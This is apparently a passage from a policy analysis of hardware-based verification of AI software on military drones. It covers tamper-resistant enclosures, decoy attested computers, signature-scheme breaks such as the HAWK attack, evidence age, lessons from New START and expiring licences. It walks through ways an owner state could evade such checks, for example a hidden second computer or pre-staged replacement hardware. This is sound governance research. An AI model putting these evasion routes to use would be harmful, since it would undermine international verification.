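An enclosure that supplies the key uses a physically unclonable function. The device measures tiny, random features of the enclosure, such as the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in its walls, and calculates the key from them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that this protects the device even without power, which would suit a drone that spends years in a warehouse. But calculating the key can take seconds, so a running device may also need fast sensors to detect an attack.

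*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* judges that nation-states can probably defeat even the best tamper-resistant enclosures available today. It counts four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard, and reports no known public break of any of them. It can't estimate what defeating the enclosure would cost per device, which would matter a good deal to an owner state with 340 drones to alter. An owner state could practise on spare devices in secret and attack the ones in service only after it had a reliable method.

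If tampering erases the key, an owner state with an incriminating log could drill into the enclosure on purpose and blame battle damage. The device should therefore destroy only the key and leave the old records, which the verifier can still check. The two states could also agree on a normal rate of accidental erasures. At 1% a year, a fleet of 340 devices should lose three or four keys annually, and an owner that lost 20 would have to explain why.

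The features that keep the owner state out of the enclosure also hinder inspectors, who can't open it to look at the chip without destroying the key. Manufacturers of certified devices also publish little about how their defences work. Inspectors could pick a few drones at random, collect their logs, have each drone's device sign a fresh challenge, and only then take the device apart. The owner state would fit a replacement from a jointly sealed stock. Because the chip has had access to the drone's memory, the owner would want the examination done on its own territory and would keep the remains.

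Publishing the design would make the inspectors' work easier. Aarne and Petrie recommend openness about the production safeguards, because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which will know the safeguards anyway. The same reasoning applies to the chip and its enclosure, which would leave the key as the only secret.

### Can two rivals trust any chip?

Cankaya recommends that researchers give low priority to developing chips that two rival states can both trust. He writes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could accept, and have failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

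Paired chips, like Cankaya's plan for data centres, let each state rely on its own equipment. The two proposals differ on what protects the hardware. Cankaya expects guards, cameras or other sensors to be necessary for the foreseeable future, and he doesn't rely on seals or signing keys alone. Aarne and Petrie rely more on the enclosure, but they also want random inspections because they doubt it would be perfectly tamper-proof at first.

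The nuclear experience leaves some hope for a drone's recorder, because hashing memory and signing the result is one of the simplest jobs a security chip can do. Two states might well agree on a chip that does only this. But an owner that wants to open the chip could have months to try unobserved, and Cankaya's scepticism that it would withstand this seems justified.

### What is different about a weapon

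Weight matters far more on a drone than in a data centre. Suppose a small drone can carry 2 kg, and the two chips, their enclosure and a battery weigh 200 g. The owner state would give up a tenth of the payload to reassure an enemy. A signing chip uses little power, but an enclosure large enough to hold the AI computer as well would trap that computer's heat. In a data centre, designers could let air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path for a tampering tool, but on a drone, dust or salt might clog the foam.

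Capture is a more serious problem. An enemy that recovers a crashed drone doesn't have to hide its tampering, whereas designers of verification systems usually assume that a cheat wants to stay hidden. The enemy can destroy several chips while learning to read one, and the method may then work on every chip of that design. The drone carries both paired chips, so anyone who extracts both keys can forge records with both signatures. If the captor is also the foreign verifier, the owner state can't expect it to disclose that it has the keys.

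An owner state could reduce these risks by having the drone erase its keys when it crashes or loses contact for too long. The time limit would be hard to set. If it is shorter than the drone's longest mission, uncompromised drones will erase their keys in flight, and the owner will be unable to prove anything about the rest of the trip. If it is much longer, a captor has more time to reach the key. Both states would have to witness the replacement of an erased key and add the new one to their tables.

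### Tying the chip to the weapon

Even a perfect chip would prove only what it measured. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that the root of trust in an AI chip could be a decoy, with no working connection to the rest of the chip. On a drone, the whole attested computer could be a decoy that ran the disclosed model and signed accurate measurements while a second computer flew the drone and chose its targets.

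No one has a good answer to this yet. Aarne and Petrie call the use of flexHEGs in military systems "still quite speculative". They list two open questions: how to build the chip into a drone so that nobody could easily swap it for an unrestricted one during a war, and how other states could check this without learning too much about the rest of the drone.

A partial measure would be to make the weapon accept commands only from the attested computer. At a joint inspection, the computer and the unit that releases the weapon would exchange public keys. The computer would then include a counter in every command to fire and sign it, and the release unit would reject any command with an invalid signature or an old counter value. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes something similar for data centres, where the guarantee processor would sit on the only path into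 the AI chip.

The owner state could replace the release unit too, but it would then have to build and install two false parts, and inspectors would have two chances to find one. Sealing the computer and the release unit in a single enclosure would be more secure, because it would leave no exposed cable between them. But the enclosure would add weight, and mechanics would need a new seal after every repair.

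The verifier could also compare the log with its own observations of the drone. If its radar tracked the drone for three hours on 9 May and the attested computer recorded no flight that day, another computer must have been flying it. A state could evade this check by leaving the attested computer switched on and feeding it the same camera images as the hidden one. The verifier could then detect the substitution only if the log included the model's outputs and it could compare them with what the drone did. Even then, if the hidden model usually made the same choices as the disclosed one, the verifier would rarely see enough to tell them apart.

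All these measures work best in peacetime, when a hidden computer has to escape detection in every inspection of the wiring. They do little to prevent the swap that worries Aarne and Petrie. An owner state could store 340 replacement computers and release units in a warehouse, leaving no trace in any drone's log, and install them when a war began.

### Signatures that outlast their mathematics

A drone may stay in service longer than its signature scheme remains secure. HAWK, a scheme designed to resist future quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review and was a candidate for a US standard until July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs, and the researcher guiding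 the model did not specialize in this kind of cryptography.

Anthropic published an attack on HAWK on July 28. For the smallest version, which HAWK's designers had published as a target for attacks, it cut the expected work to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected time as about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Breaking the full-size versions remained impractical, but the designers withdrew HAWK on July 29 because straightforward fixes, such as doubling its parameters, would have made it uncompetitive. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that one of the designers, Léo Ducas, says HAWK was not completely broken, and that a human reached similar results later that week.

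Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no device needed repair. But if an owner state had built it permanently into the recorders of drones meant to last 20 years, it would have had to replace every chip or rely on a scheme with a much smaller safety margin than planned. Its rival might also have found the attack first and kept it secret.

A recorder therefore needs a way to change its signature scheme. It could sign each record with two schemes that rest on different mathematics, so a forger would have to break both. If one failed, inspectors could install a replacement at their next visit. The recorder should check updates with a separate, more conservative scheme, such as one whose security depends only on a hash function. If it checked them with the broken scheme, a forger could sign a fake update and take over the recorder.

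Each replacement also needs a new check for covert channels. For example, moving from RSA to the current US quantum-resistant standard would protect the verifier from forgery by a quantum computer, but it would also give a rigged chip more capacity to leak the owner state's secrets.

If the signature scheme were broken or a key stolen, the verifier could still rely on records covered by a chain value it already held. Only later records would be in doubt, so a drone that reports its chain value every week would have far fewer doubtful records than one that reports once a year.

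## Would the evidence be recent enough to matter in a crisis or war?

Evidence age is the time between the moment the evidence describes and the moment the verifier relies on it. If a drone measures itself at noon on Monday and the verifier relies on that record at noon on Wednesday, the evidence is two days old, no matter how quickly it arrived or how strong its signature is. A drone that reports every week gives the verifier more recent evidence than one that reports once a year.

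Whether two-day-old evidence is too old depends on what the foreign verifier wants to know. In a crisis, it wants to know what the drones are running now. To check a long-term limit on forces, it wants to know whether the owner state has run only the disclosed software over the past year. After a war, it may want to know what controlled one attack on 9 May. The table compares four ways of getting evidence, using illustrative schedules.

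| Source of evidence | Age of the newest evidence at a random moment | During a crisis | For long-term limits | After a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live link, with a measurement on request | Seconds or minutes | Useful while the link works | Useful | Shows the software, but not who ordered an attack |
| One-way link, with hourly measurements and one release a day | Up to 25 hours, about 12.5 on average | Weak, because a day is long enough to change the software | Useful | Same |
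| Collection of the log every 30 days | Up to 30 days, 15 on average | Almost useless | Useful if the log is complete | Same |
| Release of engagement records after six months | At least six months | Useless | Covers only the attacks | Useful |

The age of the evidence hardly matters in the last column because the facts of a past attack don't change. But engagement records are only safe to release after a delay, so they can't help a government that has to decide within hours whether an attack is coming.

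One exception is Altmann's suggestion that states could use engagement records before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary that holds the hashes and confirms on request that a recording is authentic. After a disputed drone strike, an owner state that had already sent the intermediary the recording's hash could release the recording within hours to show that an operator had made a mistake and that no wider attack had begun. The rival would learn nothing about the strikes whose recordings stayed secret.

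### A crisis between two collections

Suppose inspectors collect the logs of all 340 drones on 1 June and will return on 1 July. On 6 June technicians load an undisclosed model, and on 16 June a crisis begins. The drones' logs contain the change, but the verifier's newest records are 15 days old and show only the disclosed software. If the crisis comes at a random time, a change made x days earlier is still unseen with probability

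1 − x/30

for any x up to 30. A change made ten days before the crisis has a 67% chance of being invisible to the verifier, and one made three days before has a 90% chance.

Random timing is an optimistic assumption, because a state that plans an attack chooses the date. It could pass the evidence collection on 1 June, load the other model overnight and attack on 2 June. The verifier would then have day-old evidence, about as recent as this system ever provides, and would probably feel safer than at any other time that month.

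The age of the evidence has to be less than the time the owner state needs to make the forbidden change. Five teams of technicians could change the software on the whole fleet in less than a day, so collecting evidence every week instead of every month would not help much in a crisis. Monthly collection is better suited to things that take months to change, such as the number of airframes.

The log can still support a long-term limit on software, because it will show the change on 1 July. This should deter a state that expects to be at peace in July and wants to keep its reputation, but it would do little to deter one that expects to be at war by then.

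### Software that changes faster than the inspectors come

The calculation treats any change of software as suspicious, but armed forces constantly change their drones' software for ordinary reasons. The war in Ukraine gives some idea of the pace. In March 2024 Nick Reynolds, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think-tank, estimated "maybe a six week learning cycle on the battlefield" (RUSI, *UK firm supports Ukrainian armed forces in drone tech race*, 2024). Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers, and describes innovation cycles of weeks rather than months or years. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) describes development cycles of weeks "or even days". Maria Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian drone project, gave a slower estimate in September 2026, that technology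 at the front can change within several months (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*).

These estimates cover drone technology as a whole, including radios, circuit boards and tactics, so they are only a rough guide to how often software changes. The table shows what a few plausible update intervals would mean for a verifier that collects logs every 30 days.

| Time between updates | Chance that the owner has updated the drones since the last collection |
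|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 36% |
| 2 weeks | 77% |
| 1 week | 88% |

The drones get new software every two weeks, so the verifier's newest record usually describes a version they no longer run. The log will eventually contain every version, and the verifier can check each one if the owner state has supplied its reference value. During a crisis, though, the verifier knows only that the software has probably changed, and it can't tell a new defence against jamming from a new rule about when to fire.

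If a drone reported one hash for its radio software and another for its targeting model and firing rules, the owner state could update the radio often without raising doubts about the model. This would help because much of the competition in Ukraine is over radio links. Molloy reports that small attack drones mainly used the 868 and 915 megahertz bands in 2023, and later spread across about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. An article from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences describes how Russian developers modified open-source flight and radio software to counter jamming. But some defences against jamming do change the targeting. Molloy notes that both sides have given drones automatic guidance for the last part of the flight, so that they can reach the target after losing the radio link.

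The treaty would also need a rule for updates that do affect targeting. Under advance disclosure, the owner state hands over the new files before installing them. With 14 days' notice and a six-week learning cycle, each update would lose a third of its useful life before installation, and the rival could prepare a countermeasure before any drone had the new version. The owner state could instead send only a commitment in advance and the files later, but the rival would not know what the update did until it received the files.

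A freeze is the simplest rule to check, because any change is a violation. Two governments might accept one for ten days in a crisis. They would still need a fast way to confirm that the drones hadn't changed, and neither side could repair a dangerous flaw discovered on day three. In a war, a frozen drone would become steadily easier to jam, so the freeze would probably end within the first weeks of fighting.

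The third possibility is to allow emergency updates and require disclosure afterwards, perhaps within seven days. Armed forces could accept this rule in wartime, and the verifier could use the log to check that they had disclosed everything. But a dishonest owner would have seven days to use any model it liked. A quota, such as two emergency updates a year, would limit how often it could do this, but a state planning a surprise attack would need only one. Advance disclosure therefore seems workable in peacetime, but in wartime the verifier would have to accept disclosure after the fact, with no assurance about which models were in use at the time.

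Even these rules would not help with the cheapest drones. According to Molloy, Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. Inspectors who returned after 30 days would find a largely new stock, and most of the old drones would have been lost along with their logs.

### How New START monitoring ended

All these schedules assume that the owner state keeps cooperating. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows how cooperation can end in stages. Both countries halted inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID pandemic, and the treaty's commission last met in October 2021, according to the German broadcaster DW. According to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear risks, the United States tried to restart inspections in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused. On February 21, 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending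 participation. His conditions for returning had little to do with missile inspections. He wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine and to bring France and the United Kingdom into the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*.

Russia stopped sending notifications about its missiles and launchers on February 28, the day it gave formal notice. The US State Department explains that the United States responded by withholding its March data update and, from June 1, its notifications. When the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, the most recent inspection was almost six years old and the most recent Russian notification almost three.

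American assessments became less certain over the same period. In January 2023 the State Department judged that Russia had probably been under the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads at the end of 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In its next annual report, quoted in Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*, the department found no significant activity above the limits as of July 2023 but warned that US confidence "will diminish over time". For 2024, it could not determine whether Russia had complied. It thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year, but had high confidence that there was no large-scale breach.

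That confidence lasted so long partly because missiles are large and slow to build. The Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of arms control experts, judged that each side could still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers fairly well from satellites and other national sources, but would become less sure about the warheads. Satellite images can also show how many drones are on an airfield, but not which AI model they run. If a state could change that model in a day, a rival's confidence would fade within days of the last report.

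Governments have agreed on very little since New START expired. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on February 11 that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did (Liang (2026), *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The two countries had also reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding, which the Kremlin confirmed and US officials did not. On November 19 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association (2026), *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*). It also gave no time frame, and Putin later said nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times (2026), *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

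### Is a refusal a useful warning?

The Russian ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, defended his country's refusal by saying that "arms control cannot be isolated from geopolitical realities", according to DW. If he is right, access is most likely to stop when relations are worst, which is also when the other side most needs the evidence. One could reply that the refusal is itself evidence, since a state with nothing to hide would continue to allow access.

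The more often honest states refuse access, the less a rival can infer from a refusal. Suppose that in five of 100 crises, the owner state is secretly preparing an attack. It cuts off access in all five, and in 30 of the other 95 to protect its defensive plans. Only five of the 35 refusals, or 14%, then come before an attack. If honest owners refused only twice, five of the seven refusals, or 71%, would come before an attack, and the rival would have good reason to put its forces on alert.

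New START is closer to the first case. The halt in 2020 was mutual and revealed nothing about either side's intentions. Russia's refusal in 2022 clearly signaled hostility over Ukraine, but the State Department still saw no large-scale breach two years later. A treaty could make refusals more informative by giving honest states a less drastic option, such as one unexplained pause each year, lasting up to seven days. A state that stopped reporting outside those terms would stand out more.

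A refusal to cooperate is useful as a warning only if the verifier learns of it in time. When inspectors come every 30 days, the owner state doesn't have to refuse anything until the next visit, so the verifier may have no warning for four weeks. With daily reports, the verifier would notice a missing one within a day. This is probably the best argument for frequent reporting, even if each report is too old to rule out a change of software. An attacker that understood this would keep sending reports until the last moment, which would require it to keep the disclosed software on its drones until then or find a way to falsify the reports.

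### Hardware that reports and hardware that enforces

The equipment described so far only reports what the drones run, and the owner state can stop handing over reports whenever it likes. Hardware could also enforce a rule, such as a security chip that blocks any targeting software not signed by both states. Unlike a report, which covers only the past, this restriction would continue to apply under radio silence or after the owner had expelled the inspectors. The verifier could then rely on an inspection from last month, as long as it was confident that nobody had removed the restriction since.

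But the lock binds the owner only for as long as it takes to replace the drones' computers. If each replacement took four hours, ten teams working around the clock could convert all 340 drones in just under six days. That would give the rival useful warning if it noticed the work, but the owner could also convert the drones secretly over several months before a crisis.

Attestation could harm an honest owner much more in military systems than in data centres, because a state whose drones stop working may lose a war, while a company whose chips stop working loses money. If every update needs the rival's signature, the rival can block repairs in the middle of a war. A fault in the chip, whether accidental or planted, could also ground aircraft that the owner needs for its defence. Aarne and Petrie warn of this danger in data centres, where deliberate flaws in a licensing mechanism could let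 one bloc restrict the other's chips.

An owner state might accept a lock that needs nothing from outside, such as a circuit that blocks the weapon's release until an operator sends a command. The rival could not block the release by withholding a signature, and most armed forces want such a safeguard anyway. But the owner would have to be sure that the circuit contained no hidden way to block every release. Software versions change often, so for rules about particular versions, a state would realistically seem willing to put only one kind of hardware in a weapon, the kind that reports the version without locking the weapon.

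### Permissions that expire unless somebody renews them

An expiring permission, or operating licence, is a compromise between the two. The drone's chip would hold a signed licence with an end date and run the targeting software only until then. The verifier would sign a new licence after each successful inspection. An owner state could no longer end the inspections without consequence, because it would lose the use of its drones when their licences expired.

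It is hard to choose how long a licence should last, because the rival signs the renewals and could refuse them even if the owner had done nothing wrong. Suppose licences last 90 days and expire evenly across the fleet of 340 drones. If renewals stopped at the start of a war, about four drones would become unusable each day, for a total of 113 after 30 days. With seven-day licences, the whole fleet would be grounded in a week. With one-year licences, the owner could fight for months before expired licences seriously reduced the fleet. This would protect the owner from its rival but hardly restrain the owner in a crisis.

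If both states' drones were under the same system, each state would have a reason not to refuse the other's licences, because the other could refuse in return. All the licences on both sides should expire on the same day. Otherwise, a state whose fleet had just received new 90-day licences would have an incentive to attack when the other fleet's were about to run out. The chips would also need clocks that neither owner could slow down.

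A softer version would let the drone keep working after its licence expired but mark every later record as unlicensed. The owner would lose most of its reason to fear the chip, because the rival could no longer use it to ground the fleet. But the chip would then only report, and the owner could withhold its records like any others.
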